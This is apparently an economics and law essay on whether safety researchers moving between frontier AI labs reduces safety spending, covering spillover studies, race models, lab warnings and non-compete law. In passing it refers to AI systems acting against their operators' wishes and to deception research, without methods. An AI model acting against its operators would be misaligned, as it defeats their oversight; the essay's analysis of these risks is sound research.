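Studies of citations usually miss people who change jobs and never file another patent. Kaiser, Kongsted and Rønde (2014), in *Does the mobility of R&D labor increase innovation?*, avoided this by linking the patents of every Danish firm active in research between 1999 and 2004 to employment records for its research workers. Firms that hired research workers went on to patent more, especially when the workers came from firms that patented a lot. A commentary on the study by the patent-law blog Written Description, *labor mobility and patenting propensity* (2015), gives the average increase in patent applications as 30 per cent.

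More surprisingly, firms that lost workers also patented more, provided the workers had gone to another firm that patented. In an earlier version of the study, *Labor Mobility, Social Network Effects, and Innovative Activity* (2011), Kaiser and colleagues suggested that people who leave stay in touch with their old colleagues, and estimated that the former employer gained more from this contact than it lost. *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?* reports a similar pattern in the semiconductor industry, where firms that lost employees became more likely to cite the patents of the firms that had hired them. If this happens at AI labs, a lab that loses researchers gets some knowledge back from the labs that hire them.

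Written Description doubted that departures caused the increase. Firms in a fast-growing field patent more and also hire more of one another's staff, so growth could explain both. The old employer's gain also depended on how much the new firm patented rather than on what the departing worker did there, and one contact seems unlikely to give a firm access to everything its competitor was doing. Kaiser and colleagues partly answered the objection by accounting for industry growth and the timing of moves, and by finding that the two firms cited each other's patents more.

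Another possibility is that firms hire away the best people, who would have done good work anywhere. *Markets for Inventors*, a study of inventors at IBM, found that the quality of inventors' work was one reason they moved to other companies. *The Role of University Scientist Mobility for Industrial Innovation* (2013) used the Danish records and found that new recruits contributed more to innovation than long-term staff. This could be because the recruits brought new knowledge or because the firms had chosen well.

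An AI lab that loses a researcher to a rival is less likely to learn from the rival's work in return than a semiconductor firm is. Patents are public, so a chip company can study its former engineers' new work and ask them about it. A frontier lab may never publish its deception tests, and the researcher it hired has promised to keep them confidential. The researcher's former lab may learn little beyond what is in the rival's papers.

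### Evidence from AI workers

Two recent studies look at AI workers directly. Wang and colleagues searched 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023 for AI-related words in job titles and descriptions, and found about 1.2 million AI workers. For each of 3,502 listed companies, they looked at the firms it had hired its AI staff from and calculated what share of those firms' workforce were AI workers. They then asked whether companies that hired from firms with a larger share of AI workers had higher sales than others with the same capital, materials and number of staff.

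Companies that hired from firms with a 10 per cent higher share of AI workers had only about 0.05 per cent higher sales. Earlier studies of IT staff had found effects four to six times as large, but IT workers were also about ten times as numerous. Wang and colleagues concluded that, per worker, AI spillovers are two to three times as large as those from IT. The effect was still positive when they used differences between states in the enforcement of non-compete clauses to test whether the hiring caused the higher sales. Their main estimates compare different companies in the same industry, so some of the gain may reflect better companies recruiting from better firms.

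Wang and colleagues also found that the gains came mainly from hiring people who had worked in "flat" firms, with few layers of management, or in firms that ran many experiments. They argue that AI staff in such firms learn how to make models work in practice, which is useful to their next employer. This argument applies well to safety research, much of which consists of running experiments. However, they measured flatness as the number of employees per management level, with a maximum of twelve levels. By this measure, a company with 100,000 employees and twelve levels is far flatter than a start-up with 50 employees and four. The finding may therefore partly reflect hiring from large companies.

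For premise 3, the most important gap is that the calculation doesn't show who gained from the extra sales. It includes the number of staff but not their pay, so much of the gain may have gone to the hired workers as salary. If so, the hiring firm paid for what they knew, and whether the previous employer benefited depends on what the workers had earlier agreed to give up.

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (October 2026) maps workers' moves between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. The top tenth of recruiting companies made 73 per cent of AI hires in 2022, up from 56 per cent in 2010. Even so, the leading companies changed more often in AI than in the rest of the labour market. In the United States, 73 per cent of the companies at the centre of the AI network were still there a year later,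 compared with 91 per cent in the network for other workers.

A company counted as central if it hired from other central companies. A rise of one standard deviation in centrality was associated with a market valuation about 2.3 per cent higher the following year, after allowing for workforce size and other factors. Among 136 companies whose centrality rose sharply, valuations rose by about 10 per cent relative to similar companies without such a rise. Revenue also rose, but the evidence for higher earnings was much weaker. Investors may have been valuing the knowledge that new staff brought, or a promising company may have attracted both staff and investors. The study notes that its financial measures do not directly capture the transfer of knowledge.

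Both studies measure general AI skill, not safety know-how. A researcher who studies deception in AI models and an engineer who builds shopping recommendations would both count as AI workers. The studies include only hiring by listed companies, so they miss moves into OpenAI and Anthropic, which were still private in the years covered. Google DeepMind appears only as part of its parent company, Alphabet. The studies support the idea that AI workers carry useful knowledge between large companies, but the claim that safety researchers do the same between frontier labs is still an inference from other fields.

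### How much of the return a firm keeps

Hiring is only one way that other firms benefit from a company's research. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, estimated the total effect on other firms using data on American firms from 1981 to 2001. They judged how close two firms were in technology by comparing the fields of their patents, and how directly the firms competed by comparing the markets they sold in. To isolate the effect of research spending, they used changes in federal and state tax credits, which lowered the cost of research for some firms more than for others.

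Bloom and colleagues found that one firm's research raised the productivity of others with similar technology but lowered the market value of those selling similar products. The first effect was larger. They estimated that an extra dollar of research returned about 55 cents a year to the economy as a whole and 21 cents to the firm that spent it, with some of the firm's return coming at competitors' expense. Firms therefore had reason to do much less research than society would want. The estimate does not separate knowledge that moved with staff from knowledge that spread through publications, products or conversation, so it can't show how much of the gap would close if nobody changed jobs.

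*Scientific Labor Mobility, Market Value, and Knowledge Flows* (Dindaroğlu, 2014) studied staff movements and also found effects in both directions. Moves by scientists and technical staff between firms in a company's industry and region raised the company's market value through some channels and lowered it through others.

Frontier labs build similar models and sell them to many of the same customers, so an average for the whole economy cannot show which effect is larger for them. The balance probably also differs between safety work that customers notice and work to prevent rare catastrophes.

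## When a safer rival is good for the lab

According to premise 4, a lab loses more from a safer rival than it gains from the reduction in shared harm, meaning damage from one lab's AI that also hurts the other labs. This depends on what the departing researcher knows, so the premise could be true for one researcher but not for a colleague.

### Four kinds of safety know-how

Some safety know-how makes a model reliable and stops it from insulting people or giving bad advice. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout suggested that unreliability was keeping AI out of high-stakes work such as core banking. A lab that solved this problem would therefore lose much of its advantage if the researcher behind the solution moved to a rival.

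*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this sort of safety. In the model, one company provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. A chatbot that gives wrong legal advice about a cancelled booking damages the agency's reputation, so the agencies pay for extra safety training and will pay the provider more for a safer model. Tsoy found that competition generally makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each is partly trying to take customers from the others. The provider may spend too little, because its training benefits every agency but it bargains over its fee with each one and receives only part of what the training is worth.

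Tsoy's main model has a single provider, so the provider's underspending can't be caused by researchers leaving for a rival. Tsoy also left out catastrophes and considered only the smaller errors that more training data can reduce.

A lab could reasonably guard its methods for stopping a chatbot from being rude but give away its methods for refusing weapons requests. Businesses want a chatbot that won't be rude to their customers, but they gain nothing directly from a filter that stops a stranger getting help with a weapon. If a rival's weapons filter failed, though, the public might blame AI companies in general.

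Other safety methods also make models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, helps the model refuse harmful requests and also follow instructions, which is much of what customers pay for. Trout described work on it as incremental improvement of an established technique that remains central to the most advanced systems. A rival that hires a specialist in this technique gets a product that is both safer and better. If the rival uses the know-how to build stronger models sooner, the risk of shared harm might even rise.

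Research on dangerous-capability tests is a less clear case. These tests check whether a model could, for example, find serious flaws in widely used software. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) considers how much joint safety research would help a competitor's AI development. It suggests that work on shared protocols could be limited to what all parties already know. Testing is harder to separate from AI development, because the methods overlap with techniques for getting the best possible performance out of a model.

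A researcher who has run such tests also knows the results, which may matter more to a rival than the method. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) studied what a competitor learns when a lab warns the public about its own model. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in common software, and began helping companies repair them. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding notes that public records cannot show whether the warning changed OpenAI's plans, but anyone who read it learned that Anthropic had a model that could find such flaws.

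In Ding's model, a lab that finds a danger may or may not be far ahead in its research, and the rival cannot tell which. Suppose that 60 per cent of the labs that find a danger are far ahead, and that the rival will speed up its own research only if it thinks the chance is at least 50 per cent. Issuing a warning is worth 4 to the lab, because others repair their software and an accident becomes less likely. If the rival speeds up, a lab that is far ahead loses 4 and any other lab loses 2. Preparing the warning costs each lab some amount between 0 and 10. (The figures are invented to fit Ding's equations.)

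If the rival never sped up, both sorts of lab would warn equally often, so 60 per cent of warnings would come from labs that were far ahead and the rival would want to speed up. If it always sped up, labs that were far ahead would gain nothing by warning and keep quiet, so the rival could infer from a warning that the lab was not far ahead and would have no reason to hurry. In equilibrium, the rival speeds up in response to half of all warnings. A fifth of the labs that are far ahead warn, as do three-tenths of the others, so half of all warnings come from each group and the rival is indifferent between speeding up and not.

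Labs with the most to lose therefore stay silent more often. Even so, Ding proved that if a lab warns only to avoid an accident that would hurt it too, the warnings it chooses to give make an accident less likely overall, because the lab would keep quiet if the rival's haste added more danger than the repairs removed. This guarantee can fail if someone else pays the lab to give warnings.

A departing researcher could bring the rival the same news without any public warning. The rival might then speed up while nobody repaired anything, which would hurt the first lab and bring it no benefit. For this reason, Premise 4 is probably true of test results, but it is less clearly true of the tests themselves. A rival that can run the tests finds out what its own AI system can do, and in Ding's model a confirmed danger gives the rival more reason not to rush.

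The last kind of know-how concerns loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. A lab probably loses few customers when a rival gets better at preventing this or other rare catastrophes, and it may gain a good deal. Trout compares AI labs with American nuclear power companies after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when public and regulatory hostility hurt the whole industry. The plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and embarrassing details about both began to emerge, so other plant owners pressed them to settle. The companies also set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. The institute once got a plant owner's chief executive dismissed by passing damaging information to the federal regulator.

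The comparison is good evidence that shared harm can be large enough that companies will pay for one another's safety. But American power companies at the time mostly sold electricity in separate territories at regulated prices, so a safer neighbour took none of their customers. They also set up the institute only after the accident.

Frontier labs have done something weaker. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 (Gan 2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*). They promised internal controls and outside audits, and agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord carries no penalties, so the companies gave up little by signing it, and it doesn't show how much they would give up to make a rival safer.

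### A model of two labs

A small model shows how these gains and losses affect spending. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Two identical labs each decide how much safety research to do. Lab 1 does an amount s₁, which costs s₁²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. ("Spending" below means the amount of research, s.) Moving researchers carry a share β of each lab's know-how to the other lab. Lab 1 therefore ends up with K₁ = s₁ + βs₂, and lab 2 with K₂ = s₂ + βs₁. Lab 1's payoff is:

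aK₁ − dK₂ + h(K₁ + K₂) − s₁²/2

A lab gains *a* from each unit of its own know-how, mostly through better products, and loses *d* from each unit its rival has. It also gains *h* from each unit that either lab has, because it reduces shared harm.

If lab 1 does one more unit of research, its own know-how rises by 1, which is worth a + h. The rival's know-how rises by β, which is worth β(h − d) to lab 1 and may be negative. The extra unit costs s₁. Lab 1 keeps adding research until the cost of the next unit equals its value, and lab 2 does the same, so each spends:

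s = a + h + β(h − d)

Without mobility, *β* is zero and each lab spends *a* + *h*. Mobility raises spending if *h* is larger than *d* and lowers it if *d* is larger than *h*. Premise 4 is that *d* is larger. The value of a lab's own know-how, *a*, does not affect the direction of the change. A lab could earn a lot from its safety work and still spend more on it because its researchers can leave, if it gains more than it loses when the rival improves.

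The table compares three cases, first with no know-how moving and then with half of it moving.

| Case | Spending, β = 0 | Spending, β = 0.5 | Know-how at each lab, β = 0 | Know-how at each lab, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some rivalry (a = 10, d = 6, h = 2) | 12 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| Fierce rivalry (a = 10, d = 10, h = 1) | 11 | 6.5 | 11 | 9.75 |
| Large shared harm (a = 10, d = 6, h = 8) | 18 | 19 | 18 | 28.5 |

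With some rivalry, labs cut their spending by a sixth, but each ends up with more know-how because it receives half of the other's, so conclusion A is true and conclusion B is false. With fierce rivalry, they cut spending by about 41 per cent, which is more than the one-third threshold for conclusion B, so both conclusions are true. With large shared harm, both are false. Specialists in training methods are probably closest to the case of fierce rivalry. For researchers working on loss of control, *d* may be well below 6, and mobility would then favour spending even more.

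The amount of mobility matters too. When rivalry is fierce, a little mobility helps. Each lab's know-how rises slightly until β reaches one-ninth, then declines, and falls below its starting point once β passes two-ninths. So even if a study found that occasional departures did no harm, frequent ones still might.

In the model, a lab can benefit when its rival spends more on safety research, which is different from benefiting when it loses a researcher. An extra unit of research at lab 2 changes lab 1's payoff by βa − d + h(1 + β), where β is the share of lab 2's know-how that reaches lab 1. In the case of some rivalry, this change is negative when β is below a third and positive when it is above. Lab 1 would therefore like lab 2 to do less safety research if there is no mobility, and more if half of lab 2's know-how reaches lab 1.

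A similar switch occurs in the 1988 model by d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, which contains no shared harm. Each firm's research cuts its own production costs and, to a lesser degree, its competitor's. A competitor's research reduces a firm's sales when less than half of the saving spills over and increases them when more than half does.

The switch also changes whether labs spend too little by their own joint standard, which is the amount a single owner of both labs would choose, (1 + β)(a − d + 2h). With some rivalry and no mobility, this amount is 8, but the labs spend 12 because part of their spending only takes customers from each other. When half the know-how moves, the amount rises to 12 and the labs spend 10. With mobility, the labs go from spending too much to spending too little, mostly because the amount that is best for them jointly rises.

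The model's most doubtful assumption is that every unit of know-how is worth as much as the last. In practice, a lab that expects to hire people who know how to run a test has less reason to develop the test itself. Suppose a rival's know-how neither helps nor harms a lab, so *d* and *h* are both zero, and the value of another unit of its own know-how starts at 12 and falls by 1 with each unit it has. Each lab then spends 6 if nobody moves and 4.8 if half the know-how moves. Spending falls because each lab relies on the other, although neither loses anything when the other improves. Premise 4 is therefore sufficient for conclusion A in the model but not necessary. Know-how still rises, from 6 to 7.2, so this free-riding alone does not lead to conclusion B.

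A second simplification is that β is the same for all research. In a 1990 correction to their model, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin expected generic research to spill over more than applied development, because firms find it harder to keep generic results to themselves. By that reasoning, research on why models deceive would have a higher β than work on a filter for one product.

### Adding the public

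People outside the labs also gain when AI is safer. Suppose they gain *e* from each unit of know-how at either lab. Spending that is best for society is then, for each lab:

(1 + β)(a − d + 2h + e)

The first part is 1 + β because research at one lab adds to the know-how of both. The second part subtracts *d* because some of what one lab earns comes at the other's expense, and doubles *h* because both labs benefit when shared harm falls.

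In the case of some rivalry, with *e* at 10, each lab should spend 18 without mobility but spends 12, a shortfall of 6. When half the know-how moves, each should spend 27 but spends 10, a shortfall of 17. Yet know-how at each lab rises from 12 to 15, and the public's benefit rises from 240 to 300. Of the 11 units added to the shortfall, 9 come from the higher target, since society wants more research when it spreads and is worth more, and only 2 come from the labs' cut in spending. The shortfall can therefore grow while everyone becomes safer.

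This affects how to read Trout's argument that labs do too little exploratory safety research, meaning work that looks for new approaches instead of refining existing ones. Such research takes a lot of money before it produces anything, and most of its results are ideas, which economists find spread more easily than other assets. Many experts doubt that refinements will be enough as systems become more capable, and some want designs with mathematical guarantees of safety. The fields involved are young. In 2025, Trout dated the science of controlling useful but untrustworthy AI systems to work published less than a year earlier.

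Trout also cites a survey of machine-learning experts, 70 per cent of whom said that safety research should have more or much more priority, up from 68 per cent a year earlier. When the question's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, the share choosing either answer stayed the same, but fewer people chose "much more". Trout took this as a sign that catastrophic risks in particular are neglected. That is a reasonable reading, but respondents were asked only for their opinions about priorities, not why labs spend what they do.

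If Trout is right on both points, exploratory work on catastrophes has a high β and a low *d*. In the two-lab model, this produces a wide gap between actual and ideal spending, as Trout says, but mobility doesn't reduce spending unless the labs start relying on each other's work. Trout's case for intervention, including compulsory insurance, depends on that gap, whether or not researchers leave.

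### When safety costs speed

In the two-lab model, safety research costs money but doesn't delay anything. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead treats safety as something that slows a team down. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has an ability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster.

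Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is its enmity towards the others (unrelated to the public benefit *e* above). When nobody knows anyone's ability, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning is worth more than losing by the safety level times the enmity. But the cut also adds danger in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one time in *n* with *n* teams. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of μ/(*en*), or at full safety if that is more than 1.

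With two teams, μ = 1 and the model's maximum enmity, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, that chance rises to 80 per cent. If the enmity between the two teams halves, both choose full safety.

Enmity corresponds to premise 4 here. A team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, so if the rival wins, the team gains nothing from the rival's AI being safe. A team with lower enmity would rather lose to a careful team than a careless one. But in this model a more cautious rival is also slower, which makes the first team more likely to win. A researcher who taught a rival to be safe without slowing down would make the outcome safer if the rival won, but wouldn't improve the first team's chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't include such researchers, because each team chooses its own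 level of safety and there is no safety know-how to take to a rival.

The model can represent a researcher who carries information between labs. In the same two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent if both teams know each other's ability, because a team that knows its rival is close behind takes more risks. Hiring from a rival is one way to learn its ability. But Armstrong and colleagues also suggest sharing technologies and discoveries to reduce enmity, so movement between labs could raise or lower the risk. The net effect depends on whether former colleagues make labs friendlier, which the model can't show because it takes enmity as given.

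Gan's paper models the race in much more detail. Three labs each choose how much of their computing power to put into capability research during a "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human experts in every field. A lab that finishes the takeoff sooner has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of all three. In the main scenario, the labs put half their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they all followed one rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6 per cent.

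Suppose now that every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can get ahead, so speed no longer helps it win the prize. Each lab's research also moves all three forward, so each bears the full danger its own work adds. Gan shows that the labs then slow down to the pace that is best for them jointly. The argument is close to conclusion A, but applied to capability research. Labs have less reason to produce results that their rivals will get, and here that is a benefit. Capability researchers who leave for rivals would spread findings more slowly and less completely than publication would. Gan did not calculate the effect of partial sharing, but noted that even a delay before publication would restore some of the reason to race.

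Gan fixed safety research at 5 per cent of computing power, so the model cannot be used to test whether labs would cut it if safety researchers could leave. It can be used to estimate the effect of more productive safety research, which is roughly what a new hire's know-how would bring. A 25 per cent improvement would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if labs kept their original pace. But labs respond by raising capability research from 50 to 61 per cent of their computing power, so the chance falls only to 66 per cent. Across the scenarios with more productive safety research, this response cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the reduction in risk. A safer rival is therefore less valuable than it first appears, because it will also be faster. In the two-lab model, this means a smaller *h* and possibly a larger *d*.

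These percentages describe a scenario, not real risks. Gan took the 75 per cent and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that labs would choose to put half their computing power into capability research. The paper therefore does not measure how much real labs care about beating one another. When Gan started from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the contest explained less of the difference between racing and coordinating.

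In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research and institutions improve at a steady rate that neither firm controls. When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start equally advanced and within the safe limit cannot sustain a permanent agreement to hold back. The model bears on whether labs would wait for safety research to catch up, but not on who would fund that research, since neither firm does.

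### What labs can choose to share

A lab can aim for a different β for each kind of knowledge it has. If it gains more than it loses when rivals get its work on loss of control, it can publish that work, lend its researchers to joint projects and help rivals use the results. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that labs collaborate on safety research to avoid a race to the bottom. Labs that shared their control research freely but guarded their training methods would be acting as the two-lab model predicts. If a control researcher then left, they would lose little more than they would from an ordinary vacancy.

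Employment contracts are less selective. A researcher may know a training method that the lab wants to protect and a control method that it would happily give away, and a non-compete clause keeps both from the rival.

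## What the law lets a departing researcher do

A lab that wants to keep a method from its rivals can try to control the method or the person who knows it. Controlling the person is easier, because a lab can usually find out where a former employee works but seldom what they tell their new colleagues. Premise 2 assumes that researchers can leave for rivals, and whether they can do so immediately depends largely on where they work.

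### The lab's legal tools

To enforce a one-year non-compete against the deception researcher, the lab would ask a court for an injunction forbidding the researcher to join the rival, even for a job that has nothing to do with deception. Many disputes never reach court, because a lawyer's letter can be enough to make the rival withdraw its offer. In most American states, the lab doesn't have to pay the researcher while the non-compete lasts.

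During garden leave the lab keeps paying the researcher, who still owes it an employee's duty of loyalty. A lab paying a researcher $1 million a year will insist on a year's leave only if it expects to lose more than $1 million by letting them leave at once. A lab that gains when its rivals get better at preventing catastrophes would have good reason to waive the leave for a researcher who works on that. Waiving an unpaid non-compete saves the lab nothing, so it may enforce one out of habit.

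Other terms let the researcher take the job but limit what they do in it. A non-solicitation clause stops them recruiting former teammates or approaching the lab's customers. A confidentiality clause stops them revealing the test scenarios. Trade secret law protects the scenarios even without a contract, and the lab can also sue the rival under it if the rival knowingly obtains or uses them. A forfeiture-for-competition clause takes money or shares only from people who join a competitor, unlike ordinary vesting, which penalises anyone who quits.

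### The rules where labs employ people

The table shows how long a court could keep a highly paid researcher from joining a rival under the law in force in December 2026. It includes Florida for contrast, although the frontier labs do little of their research there.

| Place | Longest wait under a non-compete | Pay during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| California | None | Does not arise |
| Washington State | Usually 18 months; none from 30 June 2027 | Compulsory only after a layoff |
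| New York | Whatever a judge finds reasonable | Optional |
| United Kingdom | Whatever a judge finds reasonable | Optional |
| China | Two years | Compulsory, monthly |
| Florida | Four years | Compulsory for garden leave, optional for a non-compete |

California has refused to enforce most non-competes since 1872. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains someone from a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions such as the sale of a company. According to Armstrong Teasdale's *California Noncompete, Nonsolicitation Ban Impacts Businesses Outside State*, the state's courts have read this broadly and struck down non-solicitation clauses too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in California, so a researcher there can leave one and start at another within days.

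Two more California statutes took effect in 2024. One added section 16600.5, which makes such clauses unenforceable "regardless of where and when the contract was signed" and lets workers and job applicants sue an employer that breaks it (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5*). The other required employers to tell staff in writing by 14 February 2024 that any such clauses they had signed were void. The letters were useful because a void clause may still keep workers from leaving if they believe it is valid.

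The pay consultancy FW Cook (2023) gave the example of an executive who signs a non-compete in Texas, where courts can enforce one, and then moves to a job in California. The Texas employer now breaks California law if it tries to enforce the clause. But a Texas court may still apply Texas law to a Texas contract, so the outcome can depend on which state's court hears the case.

Washington State, where Microsoft and Amazon are based, will have a similar ban from 30 June 2027, when a law signed in March 2026 voids all non-competes, old and new. The ban also covers forfeiture-for-competition clauses, according to Faegre Drinker's *Washington State Bans All Noncompete Agreements Effective June 30, 2027* (2026). Employers can keep confidentiality terms and narrow non-solicitation clauses. Until the ban takes effect, they can still use non-competes for staff who earn more than $126,858.83 a year,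 the 2026 threshold given in The National Law Review's *Washington State Dramatically Shifts Its Restrictive Covenant Landscape* (2026). Nearly every AI researcher earns more than that. Courts presume that a non-compete of more than 18 months is too long, according to the law firm Fennemore.

New York judges will enforce a non-compete if it is no broader than the employer needs to protect a legitimate interest and does not cause the worker undue hardship or harm the public. The governor vetoed a ban in late 2023. The state Senate passed a narrower bill in 2025 and again in June 2026, when it went to an Assembly committee. The bill's ban would not apply to anyone whose cash pay averages $500,000 a year or more, which leaves out many senior AI researchers. For these high earners, the 2025 version would have limited non-competes to a year and required the employer to offer paid garden leave,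 according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

Chinese law allows non-competes only for senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality. The restriction can last up to two years, and the employer must pay the former employee every month it applies. These rules would usually cover an AI researcher, so a Chinese lab can keep a departing researcher from joining a rival for longer than a Californian lab can.

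### Britain and Google DeepMind

Slaughter and May's *Labour markets in the spotlight* (2026) describes how judges rather than Parliament have made the British rules on non-competes. A non-compete is void unless it protects a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets, and goes no further than is reasonably necessary. Stopping a skilled person from competing is not a legitimate interest in itself. A lab would therefore have a stronger case for enforcing a six-month non-compete than a two-year one, and for enforcing it against a researcher who had worked on unreleased models than against one who had not.

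About 5 million employees in Great Britain have non-competes, typically lasting around six months, according to Boys & Maughan's *Government Seeks Views on Reform of Non-Compete Clauses*. London-based Google DeepMind reportedly uses longer ones for some staff. Former employees told Business Insider in 2025 that six months was common, including for some people who had worked on Gemini models, and that senior researchers had received a year. heise online's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year* repeated the report and included Google's reply that the terms were standard in the market. DeepMind reportedly keeps paying people while they wait, so the arrangement costs it about as much as garden leave would.

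A safety researcher who had worked on Gemini or held a senior post could fall within either group. The restrictions slow departures but do not stop them. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported that DeepMind was losing people to rival labs and start-ups. A year's wait may matter a great deal, because a researcher's knowledge of an unreleased model loses most of its value once the model has a successor, though their skill at spotting deception probably stays useful for longer.

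Some DeepMind contracts also include a lifetime ban on criticising the company, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Google replied that it did not apply the ban to former employees and had changed the contracts of new hires. Such a ban might discourage a safety researcher from explaining in public why they left, but it does not stop them from joining a rival.

The British government has promised to change the law. An earlier government proposed a three-month limit on non-competes in 2023 but never enacted it, according to the law firm Blake Morgan. In November 2025 the current government issued a working paper whose options included the same limit, different limits for large and small companies, and a complete ban. A three-month limit would cut DeepMind's reported restrictions by half to three-quarters.

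On 9 October 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that the government would legislate to stop non-competes from hindering hiring by start-ups. Crane (2026), in *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*, noted that the announcement gave no detail of how the law would work. The AI industry had pressed for such a law. Sizov (2026), reporting in Ukrainian, described an open letter from Inherent Labs, a start-up founded by DeepMind alumni. Its twenty signatories, all founders, called for an end to non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave.

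The reform may do little for researchers if it covers only non-competes. Ward-Brennan (2026) argued in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory* that firms would use garden leave more. DeepMind already pays its staff during their non-competes, so it could rewrite a six-month non-compete as a six-month notice period at little extra cost. The reform would matter more at firms that currently don't pay staff during non-competes.

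### The federal rule and Florida's answer to it

In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, issued a rule that would have banned almost all non-competes across the United States, as California does. Only existing clauses for senior executives could have remained, so the rule would have freed almost every researcher at a frontier lab. Employers sued, and in August, two weeks before the rule was due to take effect, Judge Ada Brown of the federal court in Dallas set it aside for the whole country. She ruled that Congress had not given the commission the power to make the rule, and that the commission had not justified so broad a ban. In September 2025 the commission, under new leadership, dropped its appeal and chose to pursue individual employers instead.

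That left the matter to the states. Florida's CHOICE Act, in force since July 2025, allows non-competes of up to four years for people who earn more than twice the average wage in their county. If a former employee appears to have broken one, a judge must order them to stop, and the employee needs strong evidence to have the order lifted. An employer can instead keep someone on garden leave for up to four years if it keeps paying their base salary.

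The Act's supporters argued that companies invest more in their staff and research when competitors cannot benefit by hiring those staff away. This is the reasoning behind conclusion A. The British government, by contrast, holds that non-competes limit the spread of knowledge and can weaken the incentive to innovate.

### Skills, secrets and what a researcher remembers

In California, Section 16600 voids promises not to work for a competitor, but not promises to keep secrets. A researcher there can join a rival immediately but may not take a project on AI deception with them. The code and test scenarios belong to the first lab, and copying them to a personal laptop could bring a lawsuit or even a criminal charge.

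Unwritten know-how is harder to classify. An employer's secret still belongs to the employer when a researcher carries it only in memory. In 1999 Washington's Supreme Court held that an insurance agent who used a memorised client list was as liable as one who had taken a copy. Courts have to decide whether the information is the employer's secret or part of the worker's general skill.

Most of the deception researcher's unwritten know-how probably counts as skill. The whole field shares the habits that Li and colleagues call collective knowledge, so no lab can claim them as secrets. If the lab has kept quiet about which older test suite it adapted, that might be a secret, though a small one.

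Knowledge of what doesn't work is the most awkward case. The model statute on which most American states base their trade secret law covers research showing that a process fails, because that knowledge saves a competitor the expense of finding out. But a researcher who spent six months on a failed method can hardly avoid using that knowledge at the next lab. Some American courts have dealt with this problem by keeping the person out of the new job. In 1995 a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept a former PepsiCo manager from working on a competitor's drinks for about five months, because he could not help drawing on PepsiCo's plans. California's courts reject this approach because it would amount to a non-compete the employee never signed. Federal trade secret law also forbids judges to block someone's new job merely because of what they know.

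### Suits between AI companies

Where non-competes are void, a lab's strongest remaining legal option is to sue over trade secrets. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* said AI companies were turning to these suits because they were competing fiercely for engineers and had few other ways to protect their technology.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing former staff of taking source code and other confidential information to their new jobs there. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, dismissed the case in February 2026. She found nothing in it to show that OpenAI had encouraged any theft or that the new hires had used stolen secrets there (North Carolina Lawyers Weekly, 2026). xAI had mainly pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at about the same time.

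xAI tried again in March, with a complaint that centred on one former senior engineer. In June Lin dismissed that too, and did not allow another attempt. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), she found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced the engineer to disclose anything confidential, or that OpenAI's staff knew he might have. The part of the ruling that matters most for unwritten know-how appears in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Lin held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging them to steal secrets.

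A rival could therefore ask the deception researcher in an interview what they had worked on without giving the lab grounds for a successful lawsuit. Asking for the scenarios would be much harder to defend in court. The litigator Sarah Tishler, whose comments the law firm Beck Reed Riden republished, said that xAI had to show that OpenAI received and used the secrets. Evidence that a new hire had downloaded files would not be enough by itself. A lab that suspects a leak will rarely be able to prove receipt and use before a case begins, because the rival holds the evidence.

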